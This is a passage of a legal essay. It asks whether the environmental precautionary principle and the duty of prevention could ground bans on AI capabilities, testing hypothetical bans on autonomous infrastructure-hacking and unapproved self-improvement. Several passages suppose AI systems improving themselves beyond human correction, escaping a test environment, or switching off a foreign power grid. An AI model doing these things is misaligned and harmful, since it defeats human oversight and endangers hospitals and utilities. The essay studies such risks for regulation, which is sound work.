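# Applying the Environmental Precautionary Principle to Bans on AI Capabilities

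## What does environmental precaution say, and what are AI capability bans asking of it?

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental law and policy that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. It began in national law. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 let the authorities restrict or ban an activity on the mere risk of an environmental hazard, according to *The Precautionary Principle*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. German law developed a similar idea, the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (principle of foresight), in the early 1970s. Governments then wrote precaution into agreements on the North Sea, the ozone layer and the climate. Nicolas de Sadeleer's *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* counts some 60 multilateral treaties that contain it.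 The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which does not itself bind states.

Some lawyers now cite the principle as authority for restricting advanced AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that precaution is a general principle of international law (a disputed point) and that states therefore have a positive obligation, under the human right to life, to regulate AI that might threaten human existence. That obligation does not specify the kind of regulation. One of the most demanding kinds is a capability ban, which prohibits developing or possessing an AI system that can do a given thing, whether or not anyone has used it to do so.

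### The four elements of Principle 15

The first sentence of Principle 15 requires states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois (2019), in *The Role of International Law in the Promotion of the Precautionary Principle*, take "capabilities" to mean each state's own scientific knowledge and technical means, so the word does not refer to what a machine can do. The second sentence contains the rule itself. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The rule has four elements: a threat, uncertainty, a response, and a condition on the response.

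The Rio text requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *Third Leg of the Tripod*, Trouwborst's study of precaution in international law, places harm on a sliding scale that rises from adverse change in the environment to significant harm (tangible and measurable, not trivial), and then to serious or irreversible harm. Damage ranks higher if it lasts longer or spreads further. The convention on the north-east Atlantic sets a lower bar than Rio. It requires only "reasonable grounds for concern", as de Sadeleer points out, and its parties need not expect the damage to be serious.

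Uncertainty differs from low probability. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, contrast death by lightning with death from mobile-phone radiation. Both may be improbable, but the lightning risk is well understood, while scientists were unsure whether phones cause brain tumours at all. De Sadeleer describes several ways the science can fall short: the relevant disciplines may be too undeveloped to explain cause and effect, there may be too many variables for any amount of research to separate, or the data may be missing, out of date or contradictory. In each case, a suspected risk can be enough for precaution to apply, though treaties differ on how much evidence must support the suspicion.

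Principle 15 barely specifies what the response should be. It refers to "measures" without naming any, so monitoring, emission limits and a moratorium are all candidates. Wiener and Rogers insist that precaution need not mean prohibition, as when engineers build bridges to hold more weight than they expect instead of stopping people from crossing them.

The principle also refers to "cost-effective" measures. The Bergen Declaration, which European and North American governments had adopted two years earlier, contains almost the same sentence without that term. *Whose Precaution After All?* (Wiener 2003) records that the United States first resisted the clause on precaution in the negotiations over the 1992 climate treaty, then secured the addition of "cost-effective". In ordinary usage, a measure is cost-effective if no cheaper one gives the same protection. The condition therefore obliges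 a state to compare remedies before choosing one, and a ban must pass that comparison too.

### Precaution and the older duty of prevention

Precaution grew out of an older rule, the duty of prevention, and people often confuse the two. Principle 2 of the United Nations' declaration restates the duty of prevention, which requires states to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. Lawyers call such damage transboundary harm, and the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the duty in draft articles in 2001. The standard is due diligence, which means that states must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but need not guarantee that none occurs. De Sadeleer applies prevention to risks that experts can assess and calculate, and precaution to risks that they only suspect.

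The model case for prevention is a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border with the United States. According to the arbitral award in the *Trail smelter case* (United Nations, 1941), the plant released about 5,000 tons of sulphur a month in 1916 and close to 10,000 in 1930. The sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged farmland and forest in Washington state. A farmer made the first formal complaint in 1926. In 1935, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments appointed a three-member tribunal to deal with any later damage.

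By then the harm was thoroughly documented. Both governments had installed automatic gas recorders in the valley. Two scientists working for the tribunal used balloons and aeroplanes to track the fumes over three growing seasons. They confirmed that in summer the gas tended to come down at about nine or ten in the morning, when the sun disturbed the layers of air that held it. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes fumes to injure another state's territory or the people or property there. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" established the injury.

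The tribunal let the smelter keep operating under a system of controls, with recorders and emission limits tied to the weather. It also accepted some remaining risk. *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* cites as a precedent a Swiss dispute between two cantons over a shooting range that endangered the territory of one of them. The Swiss federal court allowed shooting to resume after safety improvements and thought that demanding the removal of all danger went too far.

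Precaution does not require convincing proof of injury. A state applying it at Trail could have limited the fumes on reasonable suspicion in the 1920s, before the recorders and the balloon flights. Prevention and precaution have since moved closer together. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", as an analysis on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog explains. A lawyer who relies on prevention alone still has to show a risk that the state knew of or should have known of, while one who adds precaution can start with less evidence.

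### Permission, duty and burden of proof

People disagree about how much the principle requires once its conditions are met. Wiener and Rogers sort its many formulations into three versions of increasing strength.

In the weakest version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. A government may regulate before the proof is complete, and an opponent cannot defeat the regulation just by pointing to gaps in the science. Wiener and Rogers place the Bergen wording in this category, and the second sentence of Principle 15 is nearly identical. They object that this version does not help anyone decide what to do, because full certainty never arrives and every decision is made under uncertainty.

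The middle version requires a government facing an uncertain threat to act, rather than only permitting it to. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a statement of this kind at the 1998 Wingspread conference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes it as stronger than the Rio text. Wiener and Rogers object that nobody can be sure which measure would prevent a harm when its cause is uncertain.

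Trouwborst finds a duty in Principle 15 as well, reasoning that a rule against postponing measures makes sense only if states ought to take them. Most treaty provisions on precaution also use "shall" or "should" rather than "may". On this reading, a state has a right to act when it has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, and an obligation to act when the feared harm is serious or irreversible. Trouwborst acknowledges a gap in the argument. Read strictly, Principle 15 rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse, so a state might still delay for economic or social reasons. Even if the duty exists, it is a duty to take some action against the threat, which need not be a prohibition.

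The strongest version puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity, who may not proceed until they have shown that the risk is absent or acceptable. The Swedish act of 1969 worked this way, and the Wingspread statement also places the burden on the proponent. How strict this version is depends largely on what the proponent has to prove. Wiener observes that requiring proof of "no harm" would amount to a ban, since no activity, including medicine, could meet that standard. International courts have been wary of this version. According to Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois, none had reversed the burden of proof on precautionary grounds as of 2019.

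### Four points at which a rule can intervene

Damage like that caused by the Trail smelter comes at the end of a sequence. Someone devises a process, someone builds a plant that can carry it out, the plant runs, and crops downwind fail. Legislators can intervene at any of these stages, and they can do the same with AI.

| Where the rule acts | Smelting | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The damage | Canada pays for injured land in Washington | A developer pays for a blackout that its model caused |
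| The activity | The smelter cuts its emissions on still mornings | No one may use a model to break into a power grid |
| The ability | No one may build a smelter big enough to send fumes over the border | No one may develop a model able to break into a power grid |
| The research | No one may work on the smelting process | No one may study training methods that would give a model this ability |

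The first two smelting rules are real and the other two are invented. Environmental laws mostly resemble the first two. Standards for vehicle exhaust limit what comes out of a running engine. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 acts before anything escapes into the air, by capping and phasing out the production and consumption of substances that deplete the ozone layer, but it still limits an activity rather than the ability to make the chemicals. Even the moratoria on genetically modified crops in countries such as Peru and Germany, which IISD offers as a good example of the principle at work, cover only cultivation. They don't restrict the ability to modify a plant or the laboratory work behind it.

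Most environmental rules act on the damage or on the activity that causes it, but there are exceptions, and the precautionary principle has some room for more. Trouwborst holds that precautionary action can apply to all plans, activities, products and technologies that might threaten the environment, and a plan or a technology can exist well before anyone does harm with it.

Capability bans prohibit an ability and research into it, whereas use bans prohibit only using an AI system for a given purpose. A company that owns a model capable of blacking out a city would violate a ban on that capability even if nobody used the model that way, which a use ban would allow.

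### Two sample bans

Two short rules, constructed as examples rather than quoted from any bill or treaty, will serve as test cases. The dangers behind them are familiar. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes cyber offence and loss of control among the six commonly discussed catastrophic risks it examines.

The first, the cyberattack ban, prohibits developing a model that can break into critical infrastructure without human help. Critical infrastructure means systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water and hospitals. A developer would break the ban by creating such a model, even if it kept the model on an isolated computer and used it only to look for weaknesses in its own network.

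The self-improvement ban forbids developing a model that can improve itself significantly without human approval. The fear here is less direct, that a model which uses each gain in capability to make further gains might pass beyond the point where people can understand or correct it. Like the cyberattack ban, this one applies to what a model can do, regardless of how it has behaved. A developer is in breach if its model could improve itself significantly without approval, even if a person has approved every change so far.

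Both rules forbid developing the model, so they cover the work that would create the ability as well as the finished system. Neither makes an exception for a developer who can prove that its model is safe. This makes them stricter than even the strongest version of precaution, under which a prohibition ends once the proponent meets the burden of proof.

Between these bans and the smoke at Trail there are seven mismatches:

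- Principle 15 exists to protect the environment, while the two bans protect computer networks, public services and human control over AI.
- Sulphur dioxide injured crops and trees, but a cyberattack can stop a hospital from working without damaging a single object in it.
- The wind carried the fumes over the border, whereas a person or an AI system has to choose to attack a network, and investigators may be unable to trace the attack back to a particular model.
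- Nobody in Washington had a use for the fumes, yet the skill that finds a way into a network also finds the hole that its owner needs to close.
- Gas recorders could measure sulphur dioxide directly, and a regulator has to infer what a model is able to do from how it performs in tests.
- Environmental rules mostly leave research alone, and both bans forbid some of it.
- A state applying Principle 15 chooses among cost-effective measures, of which a ban is only one and among the most severe.

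## Does the precautionary principle apply outside environmental and health law?

The stated purpose of Principle 15, the best-known text of the precautionary principle, is to protect the environment. Neither sample ban does this, so anyone who bases such a ban on precaution has to show that the principle also applies outside environmental protection.

The fullest attempt is the article by Druzin and colleagues, which the *Michigan Journal of International Law* published in 2025. In the view of its authors, existing laws neglect the danger of human extinction in favour of narrower problems such as privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity. Their argument has five steps:

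1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it binds states generally and not only under particular treaties.
2. The principle began with the environment but has spread to public health and dangerous products, so nothing confines it to its original subject.
3. Its purpose from the start was to protect people, and AI could harm people.
4. Many leading experts fear that AI could do irreversible harm. Their alarm meets the principle's threshold, even though other experts disagree.
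5. The right to life obliges states to guard against grave threats to life, and precaution extends that duty to uncertain threats. States must therefore regulate AI.

### Status and scope

Whether the precautionary principle binds states in general is a separate question from what it covers. A rule can bind every state and still cover only one subject. For example, all states must respect diplomats' immunity from arrest, but that immunity does not extend to tourists.

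Druzin and colleagues base their account of the principle's legal status on treaties about climate, air pollution, fisheries and biodiversity, and on the opinions of judges and textbook writers. They also cite the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a branch of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 observed a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Customary law is the unwritten law that arises when states consistently follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Scholars disagree about whether precaution has become customary law. Sirinskiene (2009), in *The Status of Precautionary Principle*, finds enough practice and belief to call it a general customary rule. Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Legitimacy of International Environmental Law. The Sovereign States Overwhelmed by Obligations*, lists its indeterminate content and its place in general international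 law among the unresolved issues. The 2024 and 2025 advisory opinions on climate change strengthen the case for a binding principle, but they also concern the environment.

Most of the other evidence also comes from environmental law. Druzin and colleagues conclude from the treaties that precaution is a general principle of international *environmental* law, but by the end of the article they call it a general principle of international law. The treaties don't support this broader claim. Sixty agreements on pollution, fisheries and wildlife show that states accept precaution for those subjects, and more agreements of the same kind would show only that states accept it more firmly for them.

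Trouwborst, in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law*, accepts that the principle is customary law but denies that it applies beyond the environment. His argument depends on distinguishing the precautionary principle from precautionary logic, the ordinary habit of erring on the safe side. Governments apply precautionary logic to many matters, including war. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, since the proof might come as a mushroom cloud. Bush's reasoning was precautionary, but Trouwborst points out that the United States and other countries do not usually invoke the precautionary principle in security matters.

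On this view, a government that restricts AI as a precaution does not need a principle of environmental law to explain its decision, and such a principle gives it no legal authority to act.

Trouwborst also explains that states created a precautionary principle for the environment because environmental policy had badly lacked caution and needed an express rule to force a change, whereas health policy had long been cautious without one. Supporters of AI regulation could use this explanation. If Druzin and colleagues are right that existing laws ignore the gravest risk from AI, then AI policy today looks more like environmental policy before the principle existed than like health policy. That would be a good reason for states to adopt a precautionary principle for AI, but it doesn't show that they have already done so.

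### Health as a bridge

The case for applying the precautionary principle more widely depends heavily on its use in health law. If the principle already extends beyond the environment to food and medicines, extending it to software seems less strange.

Druzin and colleagues cite two treaties as evidence that the precautionary principle has been extended from the environment to human health: the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants and the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. Trouwborst cites the same treaties for the opposite conclusion. Both mention human health, but Trouwborst reads their precautionary provisions as protecting it from the effects of environmental pollution, and as having little to do with health hazards that reach people in other ways, such as a vitamin additive in food. Trouwborst also notes that the European Union proposed expressly including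 human health in the principle at the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, but the proposal failed. This counts against the claim that the principle had already been extended.

Trade disputes have raised this question directly. In the *Hormones* case, decided by the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1998, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from animals treated with growth hormones. A WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health required such measures to be based on a risk assessment. The European side argued that precaution was a general customary rule, or at least a general principle of law, and that the agreement should be interpreted in light of it. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" rather than a principle. Canada called it an emerging principle that might become law.

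The Appellate Body declined to choose between them, calling a ruling on the principle's status "unnecessary, and probably imprudent". It observed that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". Whatever its status, the principle did not exempt the Europeans from assessing the risk. But the judges accepted that responsible governments commonly act prudently where people might die, and they found precaution reflected in one article of the agreement, which lets a state adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. WTO members could take precautions about food because they had written precaution into a treaty, but no such clause covers either sample ban.

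The *Biotech* dispute of 2006 had a similar outcome. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about European delays in approving genetically modified products. According to a WTO summary (2006), the panel found that a general moratorium had been in effect in practice between June 1999 and August 2003. The panel said that the legal status of precaution was still debated and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. It added that the treaties containing precaution were mostly environmental. Neither ruling supports extending the principle beyond environmental and health law, though neither rejects it, and customary law can develop as states change their practice.

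European Union law is much more helpful. In *Artegodan*, a 2002 judgment about medicines, what is now the EU's General Court held that the principle applied to health, consumer safety and the environment in all the Community's activities, even though the treaty mentioned precaution only in its environmental provisions. The court also said that the authorities must take appropriate measures against potential risks and give these interests precedence over economic ones. De Sadeleer's examples show that European debates about precaution have extended to mad cow disease, the French scandal over HIV-contaminated blood, and chemicals in plastic toys.

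*Artegodan* is the best precedent for the transfer because the judges started from an environmental text and did not limit the principle to that subject, which is what Druzin and colleagues want to do. But the judges were interpreting the law of a single legal order, with its own commitment to a high level of health protection. EU governments made a weaker claim about international law. A Council resolution reproduced by Agence Europe describes precaution as "gradually asserting itself" in international law on environmental and health protection, and urges authorities to seek its full recognition in international bodies, which implies that it was not yet fully recognized.

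In 2017 the European Parliament called for robotics and AI technologies to move from research to the market only after safety evaluations that comply with the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues mention this text in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because it shows a legislature treating AI like other products to which precaution applies. However, it was a recommendation to the European Commission and the member states, and it dealt with the move from research to the market.

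### Protecting people and protecting their surroundings

Druzin and colleagues also argue from the principle's purpose, inferring that precaution began as part of an effort to preserve human life. The Rio Declaration opens by stating that human beings are at the centre of concerns for sustainable development. Twenty years earlier, the Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment had warned that the human power to transform the world could do incalculable harm if people used it heedlessly, a warning that applies well to AI.

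The dates fit this account poorly, since Trouwborst places the principle's first express appearance in intergovernmental texts at a North Sea conference in 1987, fifteen years after Stockholm. More importantly, a rule's purpose does not determine what it covers. Parliaments pass food safety laws to save lives, but those laws do not apply to bridges, even though a collapsing bridge can also kill people.

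The article quotes the Stockholm Declaration but does not develop another argument that the Declaration could support. The Declaration treats the man-made surroundings of human life as part of the human environment, alongside the natural ones. Power grids and water systems are certainly part of the man-made surroundings, so one could argue that the cyberattack ban protects the environment in this wide sense. That argument would be hard to make for the self-improvement ban, because human control over a machine isn't a feature of anyone's surroundings. Even for the cyberattack ban the reading is strained, because Principle 15 refers to "environmental degradation", and the agreements that put it into practice concern such things as air, water, chemicals and living species.

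### What counts as a plausible indication of risk?

Even if the principle applies to AI, a state needs some evidence of danger before the principle obliges it to act. Druzin and colleagues sort risks into three groups: those that experts agree exist, those that experts accept as possible but whose likelihood is uncertain, and those whose existence experts dispute. They place extinction by AI in the third group and conclude that the experts' alarm meets the threshold of "serious or irreversible damage".

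Those words describe how bad the harm must be, and extinction qualifies, but they do not specify how much reason there must be to expect it. The duty to act that Trouwborst describes also requires reasonable grounds for fearing the harm, so not every conceivable disaster triggers it.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber gave a similar test in its 2011 opinion on mining the deep seabed beyond national waters, where a company needs a state sponsor. The chamber held that sponsoring states must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage by their contractors. This duty applies even where the evidence about an activity's scope and possible harm is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The setting has something in common with AI, because private companies were preparing to do something new and governments had to supervise them before anyone knew the consequences.

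Surveys are the weakest evidence of this kind because the number of worried experts shows little about what worries them. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, which Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A minority can be enough, since the WTO's Appellate Body accepted in *Hormones* that governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". But the chamber asked for indications about "the activity in question", and a researcher who fears catastrophe in general may not have in mind either ability that the sample bans prohibit.

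Statements by scientists can be more specific. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading researchers, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This proposal is very close to the self-improvement ban, and it forbids an ability rather than a use. It adds less evidence of risk than it seems to, because in it the scientists say what they want to forbid without giving their reasons.

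Druzin and colleagues give the main reason, the possibility of runaway self-improvement, which they call an intelligence explosion. They concede that the process might run into diminishing returns and stop. The mechanism is a coherent hypothesis, but whether it counts as an "indication" without supporting observations is open to argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out a stricter standard in *Pillbox 38* (2016), where it said that legislators had to act once they became aware of "serious scientific information" alleging potential health risks from a relatively new product. A theory supported by some experimental results would meet that standard more easily than a theory alone.

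Laboratory evaluations can provide such results, but they are more useful for the cyberattack ban than for the other ban. If a model gets into a realistic copy of a utility's network without human help, it has shown almost exactly the ability that the cyberattack ban prohibits. The remaining steps to harm are well understood, because people already attack networks and the effects of power cuts are well known. One sound evaluation could therefore be a plausible indication of risk.

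For the self-improvement ban, an evaluation might also demonstrate the prohibited ability by showing that a model can design a better successor, or improve its own training, without waiting for approval. It would not show that the improvements keep building on each other or that people would lose the power to correct the result, so those claims would still rest on theory. The evidence could satisfy the chamber's test, which deliberately allows for gaps in knowledge, but an opponent would have more to dispute.

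Incidents widen the difference between the two bans. A real intrusion in which a model carried out most of the attack would be strong evidence for the cyberattack ban, and regulators could learn from it because society can recover from most intrusions. Waiting for the equivalent incident with self-improvement could defeat the purpose of precaution. Druzin and colleagues quote Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in the 1991 climate negotiations, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." If regulators accepted only incidents as evidence, they would act too late to prevent a harm that can happen just once.

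The evidence in the article dates mostly from 2022 to 2024, which is old for this field. European courts expect authorities to base risk assessments on the most relevant and recent research. A state relying on precaution would therefore need evaluations of current models and would have to keep them up to date.

### The right to life

Human rights law offers another way to apply the precautionary principle to AI. Druzin and colleagues take this approach because an international court with jurisdiction to apply the principle to AI might be hard to find, whereas several courts and committees already monitor human rights and hear complaints.

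The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the European and American human rights conventions. It forbids states to take life arbitrarily. This prohibition does not help much against AI companies, since human rights law does not yet bind private firms directly. The argument relies instead on the state's positive obligation to protect people from threats that others create. That obligation also covers threats that no person caused. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause abroad.

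Older cases require quite solid evidence of a threat. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned protecting individuals from attack, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to life. A year earlier it had ruled against people who objected to the renewal of a Swiss power station's licence, because the renewal did not place them in specific, grave and imminent danger. A claimant who fears that advanced AI may one day escape control could hardly satisfy either test.

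The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, took a broader view in General Comment 36, its 2019 interpretation of the right to life. It required due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" and said that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also endorsed the "precautionary approach", though in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The Inter-American Court likewise referred to possible serious and irreversible damage to the environment when it linked precaution to the right to life in 2017.

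The duty to deal with foreseeable threats is general, and the committee's examples include gun violence, traffic accidents, disease and hunger. But the committee endorsed precaution in connection with environmental threats. As in environmental law, a claimant who can show that an AI danger is reasonably foreseeable does not need the precautionary principle. A claimant who can show only grounds for suspicion would have to persuade the committee to extend the principle from climate change to AI.

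Druzin and colleagues find precautionary reasoning in other European cases, even where the court did not mention precaution. The court has applied the duty to protect life to a waste-collection site and to a reservoir near people's homes, reasoning that such dangerous activities pose a potential threat before anything goes wrong. These cases show that states must act in advance, but they are weaker authority for acting under scientific uncertainty, because engineers understand fairly well how a reservoir can flood the houses below it.

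To close the gap, the article appeals to the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights so that they protect people in practice. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, told the committee that states cannot wait until the last minute to intervene and must address the causes of a violation. This argument is strong in the case of extinction, since no victim would remain to bring a complaint. But it concerns how courts and committees should interpret the right to life, and the authorities the article cites do not apply it to a technology whose dangers are disputed.

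The right to life may support the cyberattack ban more strongly than the self-improvement ban, even though the cyberattack ban falls outside the article's main concern and the self-improvement ban is close to it. Any government can foresee that cutting off a hospital's electricity threatens life, so a state may already have a duty to protect its population from AI systems that could carry out such an attack. The case for the self-improvement ban depends on a longer and more speculative chain of events, so it requires an extension of precaution that no human rights body in the article has made.

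### From a duty to regulate to a ban

If a court accepted the whole argument, states would have a duty to regulate AI. Under the human rights cases, a state must keep assessing the risks of a dangerous activity and have laws that govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. Within those limits, states can choose how to regulate. Licensing implies that some applicants will receive a licence, so the duty in these cases is more flexible than a prohibition on developing a whole class of models.

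Druzin and colleagues leave the choice among forms of regulation to later work. They come closest to a prohibition when they argue that AI products should stay off the market until their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. This rule depends on reversing the burden of proof, which they acknowledge does not yet have enough international support. It would also regulate the sale of a model rather than its creation, whereas the cyberattack ban would apply even to a model that its developer never put on the market.

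The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on "certain uses" of AI systems. One provision of the EU's AI Act prohibits placing certain systems on the market. Neither provision forbids a developer from having an AI capability that nobody uses or sells.

In one passage, Druzin and colleagues go further, writing that if designers cannot make AI systems comply with the right to life, states must consider whether continuing AI programmes are compatible with that right. A supporter of either sample ban could start from this passage, but would also have to argue that the ability itself is dangerous before anyone uses or sells it, and that only prohibiting its development would protect people adequately.

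## Does the harm have to be physical?

Principle 15 is limited to environmental harm, but the duty of prevention covers other kinds of harm too. If precaution is part of due diligence, as in the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, a lawyer could argue that it applies wherever the duty of prevention does. That would give supporters of AI regulation a rule that covers more kinds of harm, though the duty is still limited by how the harm comes about.

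The most detailed statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Pemmaraju (2023), who led the last years of the drafting, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the United Nations General Assembly took note of the articles. Their central provision requires states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least minimise the risk. Scholars treat this provision as a statement of customary law, even though the articles are not a treaty.

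### The four criteria of Article 1

An activity falls within the articles if it meets four criteria:

1. International law does not prohibit the activity.
2. Someone plans the activity or carries it out on a state's territory, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control.
3. The activity involves a risk of causing significant transboundary harm.
4. The harm would come about through the activity's "physical consequences".

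Training a powerful AI model meets the first criterion, because no general rule of international law forbids it. But this criterion makes the articles an awkward basis for either sample ban, because the Commission drafted them for activities that remain lawful. A state that fears harm may demand precautions from the state where the activity takes place, but it has no right to veto the activity, and a failure to take precautions does not make the activity itself illegal. Pemmaraju quotes Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first lawyer in charge of the topic, who hoped to see dangerous activities regulated "without recourse to prohibition".

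The second criterion normally points to the state where the developer works. It also covers planned activities, so the duty can begin before a training run starts.

Article 2 defines the third criterion broadly. "Harm" covers persons, property and the environment, so a patient's death or a ruined turbine counts as much as a poisoned river. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that "significant" means more than detectable but need not reach "serious", so the threshold is lower than Principle 15's. The damage must still be measurable by factual and objective standards. "Risk" combines probability with magnitude, and includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The latter is typical of ultrahazardous activities.

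The test for risk is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a developer cannot escape it by underestimating the danger. An activity can also become risky after it has started. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge might reveal a weakness in a structure. The same could happen with a model trained for ordinary programming if later tests showed that it could break into a power grid.

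These definitions are broad enough to help the case for both bans. A long blackout abroad would be significant harm, and supporters of the self-improvement ban can cite the wording about a low probability of disaster. But a low probability is different from an uncertain one, and the Commission requires a risk that an informed observer could recognise. Losing control of a model also does not in itself injure people, property or the environment. Supporters would have to explain what the uncontrolled model would then do to people or property in another state, and any such explanation is speculative.

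### What "physical consequences" excludes

The International Law Commission adopted the fourth criterion to keep its subject manageable by excluding harm that states cause through their policies in "monetary, socio-economic or similar fields". If a central bank raises interest rates and this bankrupts companies abroad, the articles don't cover the harm, even if it is serious and foreseeable.

The harm can be financial, but the route from the activity to the harm must be physical. Lawyers often shorten this criterion to a requirement of physical harm, which is not quite right. According to the commentary, the activity must have physical consequences across the border, and these must result in significant harm. A farmer in Washington whose crops died in the fumes from Trail lost income, and that loss would count because gas had caused it. The Commission added the stricter condition that the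 activity itself must have a physical quality and that the consequences must flow from that quality.

The Commission illustrated the condition with a stockpile of weapons. Storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in a war, so the articles do not cover a later attack. But stored explosives can also blow up by accident, and the Commission accepted that a stockpile may carry an inherent risk of disaster because of the "explosive or incendiary properties" of the materials.

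Most of the danger that the cyberattack ban addresses resembles an attack with stored weapons. A developer could keep a model that can break into a power grid on an isolated computer for years, and it would cause no blackout unless somebody used it. The danger behind the self-improvement ban is more like an accident, since it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A model capable of cyberattacks could also cause an accident if it got out of a test environment and attacked a real network.

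Dangerous models differ from explosives in their physical quality. Explosives are dangerous because of their chemistry, even in a locked shed with nobody near them, whereas a model's trained parameters are numbers in a file and do nothing on a disconnected disk. As the text stands, keeping a dangerous model is therefore more like keeping rifles than keeping dynamite. A supporter of the bans could reply that a running model is a physical process, in which chips consume electricity and signals travel along cables to open switches in a substation. But a bank's trading computers also run on chips and cables, and if those were enough to meet the criterion, it would cover many of the economic harms that the Commission meant to exclude.

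The articles would not justify a ban even on the dynamite. The owner could keep it, but the state would have to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the owner stored it safely.

### Five cases

The fourth criterion gives quite different results depending on what an AI system does. In each case below, a private company or group operates the system in one state and the harm occurs in another.

Suppose first that a data centre near a border burns gas to power its computers, and the exhaust damages health and crops on the other side. This is the same kind of harm as in the Trail smelter case, and it meets the test if it is significant. But the duty doesn't depend on what the computers are used for, so this example supports limits on exhaust but neither of the sample bans.

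An AI system that runs a chemical plant also meets the test. If it misjudges the pressure in a tank and poison flows across the border, the chemicals make the harm physical, just as they would if a person had controlled the valves. The International Law Commission mentions the 1986 pollution of the Rhine by the Swiss company Sandoz, after which the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

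The duty here falls on the state where the plant stands, even if the AI developer is on another continent. Pemmaraju describes a similar problem in the drafting debates, which were prompted by the gas disaster at an American-controlled company's plant in Bhopal. Developing countries objected that a host government might lack the knowledge or means to judge the risks of a multinational's activities on its territory. A government whose factories rely on imported AI could make the same objection. It could also decide which systems may run hazardous plants, through a use ban or a licensing condition.

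The third case is disputed. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gets into the control software of a foreign power grid and switches off the electricity without damaging any equipment. The harm is significant if hospitals and water pumps stop. One lawyer could argue that the loss of current and the deaths of patients are as physical as gas drifting down a valley. Another could answer that the activity consisted of sending instructions, which were harmful because of their content and not any physical quality.

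There is a similar disagreement in the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that a cyber operation can disable civilian objects without physically damaging them. Whether such an operation is an "attack", and so subject to the rules that protect civilians from attacks, depends on how the term is interpreted. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) distinguishes a restrictive reading, which covers only operations that cause physical harm, from an expansive one that includes a "loss of functionality". A cyber operation that causes a blackout but leaves every transformer intact is an attack under the expansive reading, but under the restrictive one only if physical harm follows. Article 1 does not use the word "attack", so neither reading settles the question here, but states have evidently not agreed on whether disabling something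 counts as damaging it.

A model that explains to a user how to build a weapon fails the test, even though the eventual harm would be physical. The explanation is information, and it injures no one until a person builds the weapon and uses it. The Commission drew the same distinction between a stockpile and a war. If the user had a laboratory accident, that would be a physical consequence of the user's own work with the materials, and the state where that work took place would owe the duty.

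AI-made election propaganda is even further from meeting the criteria. Only signals physically cross the border, and the harm is a change in what voters believe, which is close to the social and economic effects that the Commission left out. The third criterion is also hard to meet, because a state that complains about large numbers of fake videos has to establish their effect by factual and objective standards, and it is very hard to know how many votes they changed.

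### Is customary law broader than the articles?

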